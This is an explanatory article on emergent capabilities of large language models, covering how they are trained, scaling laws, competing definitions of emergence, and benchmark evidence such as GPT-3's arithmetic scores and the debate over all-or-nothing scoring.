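# Emergent capabilities of large language models

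## How language models are trained and what self-organisation means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. In the first and largest part of their training, the models learn to predict the next token. The finished models can also translate, write working programs and prove theorems, although nobody programmed them with procedures for these tasks. Researchers often call such abilities emergent, a word with several senses in this field. They disagree about how suddenly the abilities appear, what forms inside the network as they do, and whether anyone could have predicted them.

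Training starts from random numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first pretrain the network on a general collection of text, often trillions of tokens long, which can take months for a large commercial model. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is rarely fit for practical use. Post-training then adapts it with further data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

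### A function with billions of adjustable numbers

Mathematically, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, adding up to 1. To write a text, a program draws a token from that list, appends it to the input and applies the function again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what the function computes. Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters, and the largest models of 2026 have trillions.

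A person can look up every number in a language model and calculate its output for any one text, but cannot tell from the numbers how it behaves on texts in general. This is because a neural network puts a non-linear step between its layers. Without that step, the layers would combine into a single weighted sum, and each weight would be easy to interpret. For example, a weight of 3 on an input would mean that raising the input by one raises the output by three, whatever the other inputs are. In the non-linear step, each unit typically adds up its inputs, passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero or something close to it. The effect of one weight therefore depends on which later units are active, which in turn depends on the rest of the text and on many other weights. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes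 a 6.8-billion-parameter network that has 40 layers with 14,336 of these units in each, or about 573,000 in total. Each text activates its own subset of them.

These units work on one position in the text at a time, while attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. It compares the query with every key, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the values in those proportions at the current position. After "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about the country to that position, where later layers can use it. The same 6.8-billion-parameter network has 28 heads in each layer, 1,120 in total. The designers choose only the number and size of the heads,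 and training determines what each one attends to.

### One training step

According to Greene (2026) in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it, a formula scores the predictions, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text more probable. The score is called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate", which has four tokens if each word counts as one. Suppose the model predicts the first word from a marker for the start of the text, and gives the correct words the following invented probabilities.

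| Correct token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 9.904 / 4 ≈ 2.48. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some publications report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 11.9. A model that gave equal probability to twelve tokens at every step would have about the same perplexity. The loss is also called log-perplexity. With base-2 logarithms, the total for the four tokens is 14.3 bits. Greene points out that this is the least space in which anyone with the model could store the sentence, so predicting the sentence better is equivalent to compressing it further.

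Next comes the gradient. For each weight it contains one number, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all these rates in a single pass, working from the output back towards the input. The update then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

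The learning rate, η, is a small number that the developers choose. With η = 0.0002 and a slope of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.0001. If all the shifts together raise the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.03 and leave the other three unchanged, the loss drops from 2.48 to 2.37. Real training uses refinements of this rule and averages the loss over a large batch of text before each update. Hoffmann and colleagues used half a million tokens per batch in one of their comparisons.

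The training procedure does not refer to grammar, geography or arithmetic. A network that can add is better at predicting text with many correct sums, so changes to the weights that bring it closer to adding lower the loss. So do changes that only help it memorise common sums. The updates depend only on the slope of the loss, not on which of these the network is learning.

### Scaling laws

A single step reveals little about where training will end, but the final loss turns out to be fairly regular. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The width and depth of the network mattered little within a wide range. For model size, a scaling law is often written

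L(N) = E + A / N^α

where L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets how far small models lie above that floor, and the exponent α sets how quickly the gap closes as N grows. The formula takes the amount of training data as ample, or at least as fixed.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a version of the formula with one more term, B / D^β, to account for a finite number D of training tokens. From more than 400 training runs, on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, they estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The size term is then 0.35 for a model of one billion parameters and 0.16 for a model of ten billion, since every tenfold increase in parameters divides it by about 2.2. They also used their results to plan Chinchilla, which was trained with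 the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and did better on many other tasks.

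A scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs, and it can mislead. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and attributed much of the disagreement to the earlier study's learning-rate settings and its use of small models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula, when fitted to smaller runs, predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in computing power widened. Because the loss L is an average over all kinds of text, even a perfect forecast of it might not reveal a large change in performance on a task that makes up a tiny share of the tokens.

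### One unit per concept, or many

Each layer of the network turns the text into a list of activations, which are the numbers its units output. These activations have to represent concepts such as "France", "plural" or "this is a question". The simplest code would give each concept its own unit, so n units could represent n concepts. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. If each unit can be on or off, n units can form up to 2^n patterns, so ten units could represent at most 1,024 concepts instead of ten.

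The number of possible patterns is only an upper limit on how many concepts a network can represent, because patterns that share units can interfere with each other. Suppose three units represent "cat" as on-on-off and "dog" as off-on-on. If a text mentions both animals and the network simply combines the patterns, all three units come on, which may already be the pattern for "horse". Giving each concept its own unit would avoid this interference. Overlap can also be useful, since whatever the network learns about the shared middle unit applies to both cats and dogs. Real units take graded values rather than just on or off, which leaves more room for patterns that barely interfere with each other. Sharing units also makes a model harder to understand, because a single unit may have no meaning that a person could name. Experiments are needed to determine how far trained language models use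 codes like this.

### Self-organisation

If developers do not decide what each unit represents, the network can be said to organise itself. In its older and more exact sense, self-organisation is the formation of order from interactions among parts, without a designer who places each part. Crystals grow and flocks of birds stay together this way. The psychiatrist and engineer W. Ross Ashby brought the term into modern science in 1947. Brain researchers needed the concept because the cerebral cortex alone contains on the order of 10^14 synapses, and von der Malsburg and Singer argue that the genes cannot, in any naive sense, hold the full information for a structure of that size. Much of the wiring therefore has to arise during development.

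*Self-organization of orientation sensitive cells in the striate cortex* (von der Malsburg, 1973) used a computer simulation to show how part of the visual cortex might organise itself. The model was a sheet of 338 artificial neurones, initially connected at random to a "retina" of 19 cells. Nine bar-shaped patterns of light fell on the retina one after another, and a simple rule strengthened connections according to the activity of the cells they joined. This was enough to produce cells that responded to bars of a particular orientation, as cells in the visual cortex do. Earlier models had generally assumed some special arrangement in advance.

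Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising map of 1982 reduced the idea to a short algorithm. Units sit on a grid, each with its own list of weights. For every input, the algorithm finds the unit whose weights match best and shifts the weights of that unit and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards the input. After many inputs, units close together on the grid respond to similar inputs, although nobody has specified which inputs each unit should respond to.

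The same year, *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that stores memories and recovers a whole one from any large enough fragment. Each unit repeatedly switches on or off according to the signals it receives from the others, and the network settles into a stored pattern. Recall survives the failure of individual units, so no single unit holds the memory. The connections organise themselves in the other two models, but in Hopfield's network a formula sets them from the memories someone wants to store, and only the activity organises itself.

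Gradient training fits the main point in the definition of self-organisation, because nobody places the internal parts, and with billions of weights nobody could. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, rather than designing a capability from scratch. The parts also interact. The slope for one weight depends on the signals arriving from earlier layers and on what later layers do with them, so a change in one part of the network alters which changes would help elsewhere.

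Training a language model can still count as self-organisation even though people choose the objective, the data and the architecture. Von der Malsburg chose the nine bars, the size of the sheet and the learning rule, and if such choices disqualified a system, hardly any computer model of self-organisation would qualify. The error signal is a more serious obstacle. In the models of 1973 and 1982, each connection changes according to activity in its neighbourhood, and nothing measures how well the whole network performs a task. In a language model, one global number, the loss, drives every update, and backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to it. Anyone who takes self-organisation to require purely local rules and no outside target should therefore not apply the word to gradient training.

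The training target comes from the text itself, without human labels, and specifies only what the model should output. Since about 2008, some researchers have used the term "guided self-organisation" for systems in which a general objective steers the process but no blueprint dictates the result. This is probably the fairest description of pretraining. Post-training guides the process more closely because developers choose which answers to reward, but they still do not choose the units or connections that produce those answers.

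### Two questions about prediction

A process that nobody has laid out part by part is hard to foresee, but people who call language models unpredictable may mean one of two things. The first is that no one can tell, before a training run, which abilities it will produce. Scaling laws bear on this only indirectly. Kaplan, who was also the first author of the 2020 paper, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. But a forecast of general strength does not identify which abilities a model will have. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale, a remark quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure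 of Intelligence* (2026). This is a sweeping claim for a social-media post, and forecasts of particular abilities need to be checked one by one, but it is consistent with the scaling-law formula, which has no term for any particular task.

Or they may mean that no one can tell what a finished model will answer to a given input. Running the model on that input gives the answer. The model's weights no longer change, so the same text gives the same probabilities (apart from small rounding differences between machines), and fixing the seed of the random draw fixes the answer too. It is hard to predict the answer without running the model on that input, whether from its weights or from its behaviour on other inputs.

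Being able to predict what a future model will be able to do does not make someone able to predict how a model will respond to a particular request, or vice versa. A developer might correctly forecast that the next model will solve 80 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems without knowing which ones it will get wrong. And a user who has learned from long experience how today's model will respond to a certain request has learned very little about what its successor will be able to do.

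## What researchers mean by emergence

Machine learning researchers use the word "emergent" for both kinds of unpredictability, and also for things that have little to do with prediction. They took it from physics and philosophy, where it already had more than one meaning. So people who disagree about whether a language model's abilities are emergent are often using different criteria.

### New concepts at higher levels

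In physics, the best-known statement of the idea is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the universe from them. New properties appear at each level of size and complexity, and scientists need new concepts to understand them.

One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom on top of three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen move through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so in the long run neither orientation is more common. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. The same laws govern all three molecules, but only the sugar has a lasting left- or right-handed form, which chemists need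 the concept of handedness to describe.

Emergence in this sense means that explaining the whole requires concepts that the theory of the parts lacks. Scaling laws may qualify, since they contain no terms for individual weights. Kaplan and colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules, and hoped that someone would find the underlying theory. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík discusses this comparison in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

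### Properties that only a simulation can derive

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence in a way meant to avoid the impression of getting something from nothing. The definition applies to a system made of parts, where a rule D determines how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from D and the external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying D step by step. The external conditions are the starting state and any outside influences or chance events. In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole has causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts, which Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic".

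Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, expands wildly from the start. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to keep applying the rules. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

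A language model has two such rules. During training, D is the weight update, the external conditions include the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the property might be that the model can translate French by a certain training step. After training, D is the function that produces the next token, and the property might be that the generated text ends with a correct answer. The two rules correspond to the two questions about prediction, and a property can be weakly emergent under one rule but not the other.

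### Abilities that small models lack

In work on language models, "emergent" usually means something different. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the first definition specific to language models and the most widely used. Wei and colleagues trace it to Anderson through the idea that quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in behaviour. That idea is looser than Anderson's, since explaining a change in behaviour may not require new concepts.

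To apply the definition, researchers test a series of models and plot their scores against size or computing power. Scores typically stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. One test, for example, measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and one worked example in its input, did no better than chance, while Google's PaLM beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

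Wei and colleagues add that such abilities "thus" cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models. This does not follow from the first half of the definition. Small models may all fail a test while another measure, such as the probability they assign to the correct answer, improves steadily and allows a forecast. Suddenness is not part of the one-sentence definition either, though later authors have added it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for instance, describes emergent abilities as those that "appear suddenly" beyond a threshold, then notes that others dispute this.

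Whether an ability is emergent in this sense also depends on which models people have built. Havlík imagines a world in which developers have only ever used models large enough to have every ability. Nobody there could classify any ability as emergent, although the models would be the same inside.

### Abilities nobody trained for

In the loosest sense, an emergent ability is one that a model has without being explicitly trained for it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found that researchers had used the word this way to describe analogical reasoning, legal reasoning and a grasp of numbers.

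The test compares an ability with what the developers explicitly trained the model to do, but "explicit" is hard to define. Pretraining's only explicit task is to predict the next token, so on a strict reading every other ability is emergent, including grammar. On a generous reading, text that contains many translations trains a model to translate, so few abilities count as emergent. Havlík quotes a survey by Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni that reports another definition, a property the model "learned from the pre-training data", which is nearly the opposite. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an ability was explicitly trained, because they do not know what the training data contained.

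### The demand for a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, think that most claims of emergence in language models rest on the wrong kind of evidence. They start from how other sciences use the concept. Describing water as a collection of molecules requires tracking the position and momentum of every one. Fluid dynamics uses a few bulk quantities instead, such as mass and pressure, and still predicts how the water flows. Anyone who knows the bulk quantities can ignore the molecular details. In technical terms, the higher-level variables "screen off" the lower-level ones. Krakauer and colleagues consider a shorter description that still predicts to be the minimum for any claim of emergence, whether or not the emergence is abrupt.

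They then distinguish between two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" systems such as crystals, order comes from simple interactions among many similar parts. In "knowledge-in" systems such as brains, economies and language models, it comes from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight of a language model individually, so an ability may be there simply because training put it there piece by piece. They compare this to a computer program that does not work until the programmer adds the final loop. Its performance then goes from nothing to perfect, but that jump does not make the result emergent.

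Test scores therefore cannot establish emergence in a language model, however steeply they rise. Researchers have to look inside the network for the shorter description. Evidence would include compressed internal representations that the model uses, a small set of building blocks that it combines into many others, or a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues do not exclude knowledge-in systems on principle. They count flocks of birds and memory networks of the kind Hopfield described as emergent. They find the evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete. For example, a network trained only on moves from the board game Othello seemed to have formed an internal model of the board, but a later study described this as a large "bag of heuristics".

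Finally, Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less". A calculator contains many efficient procedures but cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, use the inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound, and can teach it to someone in a few words. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models do "more with more". *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) takes up the same distinction. New capabilities alone cannot refute this view, because the criterion is how efficiently a system solves problems, and a model could prove difficult theorems and still fail it. But the view is a proposal about what "intelligence" should mean, and people can study what a model can do without adopting it.

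### A defence of the term

Havlík agrees that performance curves are the wrong place to look for emergence, and calls Wei and colleagues' definition "too phenomenological" because it leaves out what happens inside the network. But Havlík concludes that the abilities of language models are emergent as a matter of course.

The reasoning draws on Bedau. Researchers fully understand the simple arithmetic that each artificial neuron does, but nobody can work out from it what the whole network will be able to do without training the network. Havlík prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation" because training actually produces the ability. Networks are also extremely sensitive to their starting weights. In one study that Havlík cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10^-10 could have the same effect as drawing new random values for all of them.

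Havlík rejects several attempts to explain emergence away. He argues that a model has acquired an ability whichever measure of performance is used, although critics have pointed out that some sudden jumps disappear under a smoother one. Other critics attribute the abilities to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Havlík replies that the input is part of the working system, and that examples and instructions are no different from other text at the level of single neurons. He adds that explaining the mechanism in detail would not make an ability less emergent, because emergence is a natural process and need not be mysterious.

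This defence is too broad, because if complexity and non-linearity are enough for emergence, every ability of every large network is emergent, whether the network has learned a general method or memorised the answers. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is very common, and allows that even a knife's capacity to slice bread might be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. But a term that applies to everything a network does cannot help researchers choose which abilities to study. The criterion of Krakauer and colleagues is more selective, but applying it requires knowledge of a network's internal workings that researchers often lack.

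### A sequence of models and a chosen measure

Many claims of emergence do not specify what varies and what counts as success. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore starts by defining an "ability observable":

A_s(λ) = the average of m(M_s, x, y) over questions x and answers y drawn from D_λ

M_s is one model in a sequence, and s can stand for size, training time, amount of post-training or some other quantity. λ is the task condition, D_λ is the distribution of questions under that condition, and m is a scoring rule that gives results between 0 and 1. All of these are part of the definition, so changing the scoring rule changes the claim.

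Zhao calls the observable an "emergence candidate" if the curve for each finite s is smooth but the curves approach a limit, A_∞(λ), that changes sharply near a critical value of λ. As an invented example, let λ run from 0 for very hard sums to 1 for very easy ones, and let

A_s(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(λ − 0.5)))

At s = 10, the model scores 0.27 on sums with λ = 0.4 and 0.73 on sums with λ = 0.6. At s = 100, the scores are 0.00005 and 0.99995. In the limit of infinite s, the model solves every sum with λ above 0.5 and none with λ below 0.5. Anderson similarly observed that phase transitions in matter are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

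In this example, the sharp change comes from varying the difficulty of the sums. At a fixed difficulty of λ = 0.6, the score rises gradually from 0.52 at s = 1 to 0.73 at s = 10 and almost 1 at s = 100. An emergence candidate therefore need not show the jump with scale that Wei and colleagues describe. Zhao also does not treat a candidate as proof of anything new inside the model. "Mechanistic emergence" also requires an internal mechanism that differs in kind from the one in small models, and Zhao expects evidence from experiments that disable or restore that mechanism.

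### One ability, several verdicts

Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition scores of 1 per cent for a model with six billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest model adds by an internal procedure that carries digits, as children learn to do at school.

| Sense of "emergent" | Is three-digit addition emergent in this model? |
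|---|---|
| New concepts at a higher level | Yes. Explaining the answers takes the concept of carrying, which appears nowhere in a description of single weights. |
| Weak emergence, for training | Probably. Nobody knows how to derive the ability from the update rule and the data without running the training. |
| Weak emergence, for answers | Not for the correct ones, since anyone who knows the procedure can work them out on paper. Which sums the model gets wrong may still be weakly emergent. |
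| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Yes, given the scores of 1 and 80 per cent. |
| Nobody trained for it | Yes if the sums were just part of the collected text. No if the developers added practice sums. |
| Shorter description | Yes. If the model had memorised the sums instead, the answer would be no, even with the same scores. |

The size at which addition emerges is also open to interpretation, because it depends on how many correct answers a model must give to count as having the ability. Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, although most of the rise in the scores given above comes at larger sizes. The size also depends on how models are trained. Researchers improved eight-digit addition in models with only 40 million parameters by training them to write out the intermediate steps.

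### Suddenness, novelty and unpredictability

Popular accounts of emergence often conflate novelty, suddenness and unpredictability, though an ability can have any one of these properties without the others. An ability is novel if earlier or smaller models lacked it. It is sudden if it goes from weak to strong over a short range of model size or training time. It is unpredictable if a forecaster with a given set of information and methods could not have foreseen it.

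An ability can be novel and sudden but easy to predict. Suppose that a model's underlying skill is 10 × log₁₀(N) − 65, where N is its number of parameters, and that it passes a test only if its skill is above 40. Models with one billion and ten billion parameters have skills of 25 and 35, so both fail. But anyone who can measure the skill can extrapolate the trend and predict that models will start to pass at about 32 billion parameters.

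A gradual change can also be unexpected. Accuracy on a task might rise slowly as models grow and then fall just as slowly, with no sign of the reversal in the smaller models. And a sudden change does not have to involve a new ability. For example, accuracy might jump to 95 per cent on a task where small models already score 60.

Repeated training runs separate the properties further. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear abruptly during training, at moments that depend on the random starting weights. The timing in any single run is therefore hard to predict, but across many runs, larger models acquire the abilities earlier and more often. Because scores jump at different moments in different runs, their average could rise quite smoothly.

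Suddenness and novelty are properties of the curve of performance against scale, but unpredictability also depends on what the forecaster knows. A better forecasting method can make an ability predictable without any change to the models.

### Does weak emergence rule out prediction?

Weakly emergent behaviour can still be predicted in principle. Bedau states that anyone who knows the rule and all the external conditions can simulate the system and predict its behaviour with certainty. For a finished language model, this means running a copy with the same input and the same seed. When the simulation takes as long as the real process, though, running it is arguably observation rather than prediction. A developer who wants to know what a months-long training run will produce gains little from simulating the whole run first.

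The Game of Life also has a stricter limit, which is that no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. This follows from a proof by John Conway, the game's inventor, that its patterns can carry out any computation. The limit does not apply to a language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens, because running the model always gives the answer. The only question is whether another method could get it with less computation.

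Weak emergence rules out an exact derivation from the rule and the external conditions that skips the steps in between. Even the claim that no such derivation exists is usually a conjecture. Bedau knew of no proof that the fate of the R pentomino requires simulation, and relied on the fact that nobody had found another way. Part of the prediction can also come from existing knowledge. People can stop the simulation at step 1,103 because they recognise the remaining patterns and already know what those patterns will do.

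Researchers disagree about whether the missing shortcut is a fact about the system or about human knowledge. According to Bedau, even a calculator of unlimited power would have to simulate the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that a definition based on what people cannot derive describes only the limits of their knowledge. Bedau also mentions a looser version, in which a derivation without simulation exists but takes more steps than any human could grasp. This version is easier to defend for language models, because nobody has proved that their abilities have no shortcuts. It also means an ability might stop being emergent once researchers understand the network better.

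Approximate predictions remain possible under either version. In general, the only way to tell whether a particular random pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, is to run it. But researchers can run many random patterns, measure how often this happens, and state the result as a law. A language model's average score on a test is the same kind of measurement.

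Havlík considers it "probably impossible" to predict which abilities a model will acquire, partly because networks are so sensitive to their starting weights. But this sensitivity may matter less than it seems, because changing one weight slightly had the same effect as starting again with new random weights, and different starting weights must usually lead to a similar loss, or scaling laws would not fit as well as they do. Overall trends may therefore be predictable even if the details of a single training run are not, just as meteorologists know that summer will be warmer than winter but cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year.

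Smaller training runs also give approximate predictions. A small run has fewer weights than a large one, and they change in different ways, so its outcome is evidence about the larger model rather than a derivation in Bedau's sense, which would require simulating the large run step by step. The forecast can be wrong, but weak emergence does not prevent it from being right most of the time.

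## Benchmark scores across models of different sizes

The first claims that language models have emergent abilities were based on test scores that stayed flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Researchers published the best-known examples between 2020 and 2022. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford argued that the steep rise often came from the scoring method. The models in those studies are long out of date, but the dispute is still open.

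### GPT-3's arithmetic

OpenAI's GPT-3 family had eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports their results on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Each test had 2,000 random problems, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The researchers put a few solved examples in the input before each question, a method called few-shot prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

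The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and scored less than 10 per cent on everything else. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition, 80 per cent on three-digit addition and 94 per cent on three-digit subtraction, but only about 25 per cent on four-digit problems and 10 per cent on five-digit ones. OpenAI had no model between these two sizes, so the results cannot show whether the scores jumped at one size or rose steadily as models grew.

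Other scores rose smoothly in the same models. In one set of tests, the models had to restore scrambled words, such as "corruption" from "criroptuon". With 100 examples in the input, performance generally improved steadily with size. The largest model scored between 15 and 67 per cent on four of the five types of scrambling, but no model could restore words spelled backwards.

### Jumps in other models and tasks

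*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) presents GPT-3's arithmetic results alongside two other cases. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25 per cent, every version of Google DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than six billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. In a family of program-writing models from Google, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 per cent at 68 billion parameters to 13 per cent at 138 billion, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This second jump was much smaller than Gopher's, and 87 per cent of the programs from the best Google program-writing model still failed.

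In the same year, a large group of researchers released BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They scored each task for "linearity", meaning steady improvement with scale, and "breakthroughness", meaning a sudden jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists detecting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements among the tasks with high breakthroughness. The BIG-bench researchers had already noticed that the jumps disappeared under measures that gave partial credit.

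Wei and colleagues collected results from GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and two Google model families, LaMDA and PaLM. They measured scale mainly by training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation before their scores rose. The table shows some of the scales at which Wei and colleagues judged that an ability had emerged.

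| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying comments as toxic | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, with written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
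| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word keeps its meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading, as the word-meaning test shows. After every GPT-3 model failed it, Brown and colleagues suggested that the architecture or training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, passed once it was large enough.

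The threshold for an ability can differ between kinds of model, however. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons, but nobody had tested them separately because of the cost. One group found that training models to follow written instructions made those with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at about 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

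Wei and colleagues also checked whether the scoring could explain the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models that scored near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward.

### All-or-nothing scoring

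The Stanford critique came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that a model's accuracy on single tokens may improve smoothly with size while the score that researchers calculate from it jumps. Their mathematical model starts by assuming that the loss per token on a task falls as a power law:

ℓ(N) = (c / N)^a

N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is

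p(N) = e^(−ℓ(N))

If an answer is k tokens long, every token must be right, and errors are independent, then the probability of a correct answer is p^k. The expected number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right | Expected number of correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
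| 0.7 | 17% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 4.95 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the score for whole answers, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The number of correct tokens, however, goes up by one each time.

The effect is stronger when p depends on size. Suppose that a model with ten billion parameters has a loss of 0.3 per token, and that the loss falls by a factor of about 3.2 with every tenfold increase in size. A model with 100 million parameters then gets 0.00003 per cent of five-token answers right, one with one billion gets 0.9 per cent, one with ten billion gets 22 per cent, and one with 100 billion gets 62 per cent. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly somewhere above one billion parameters, although the same formula applies at every size.

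Schaeffer and colleagues add that small tests exaggerate the jump. With 2,000 questions, the lowest score above zero is 0.05 per cent, so a model with a true accuracy of 0.00003 per cent will almost certainly score zero and appear to lack the ability altogether. Having few large models exaggerates the jump further, because the middle of the curve is left unmeasured.

This account also fits GPT-3's results on unscrambling words. At the time, a token averaged about 0.7 of a word, so most answers were only one or two tokens long. Requiring the exact word would therefore distort the curve much less than requiring every digit of a long sum.

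Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer is a single choice. The usual score is one point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from zero to one. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. However, the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone does not explain why they would.

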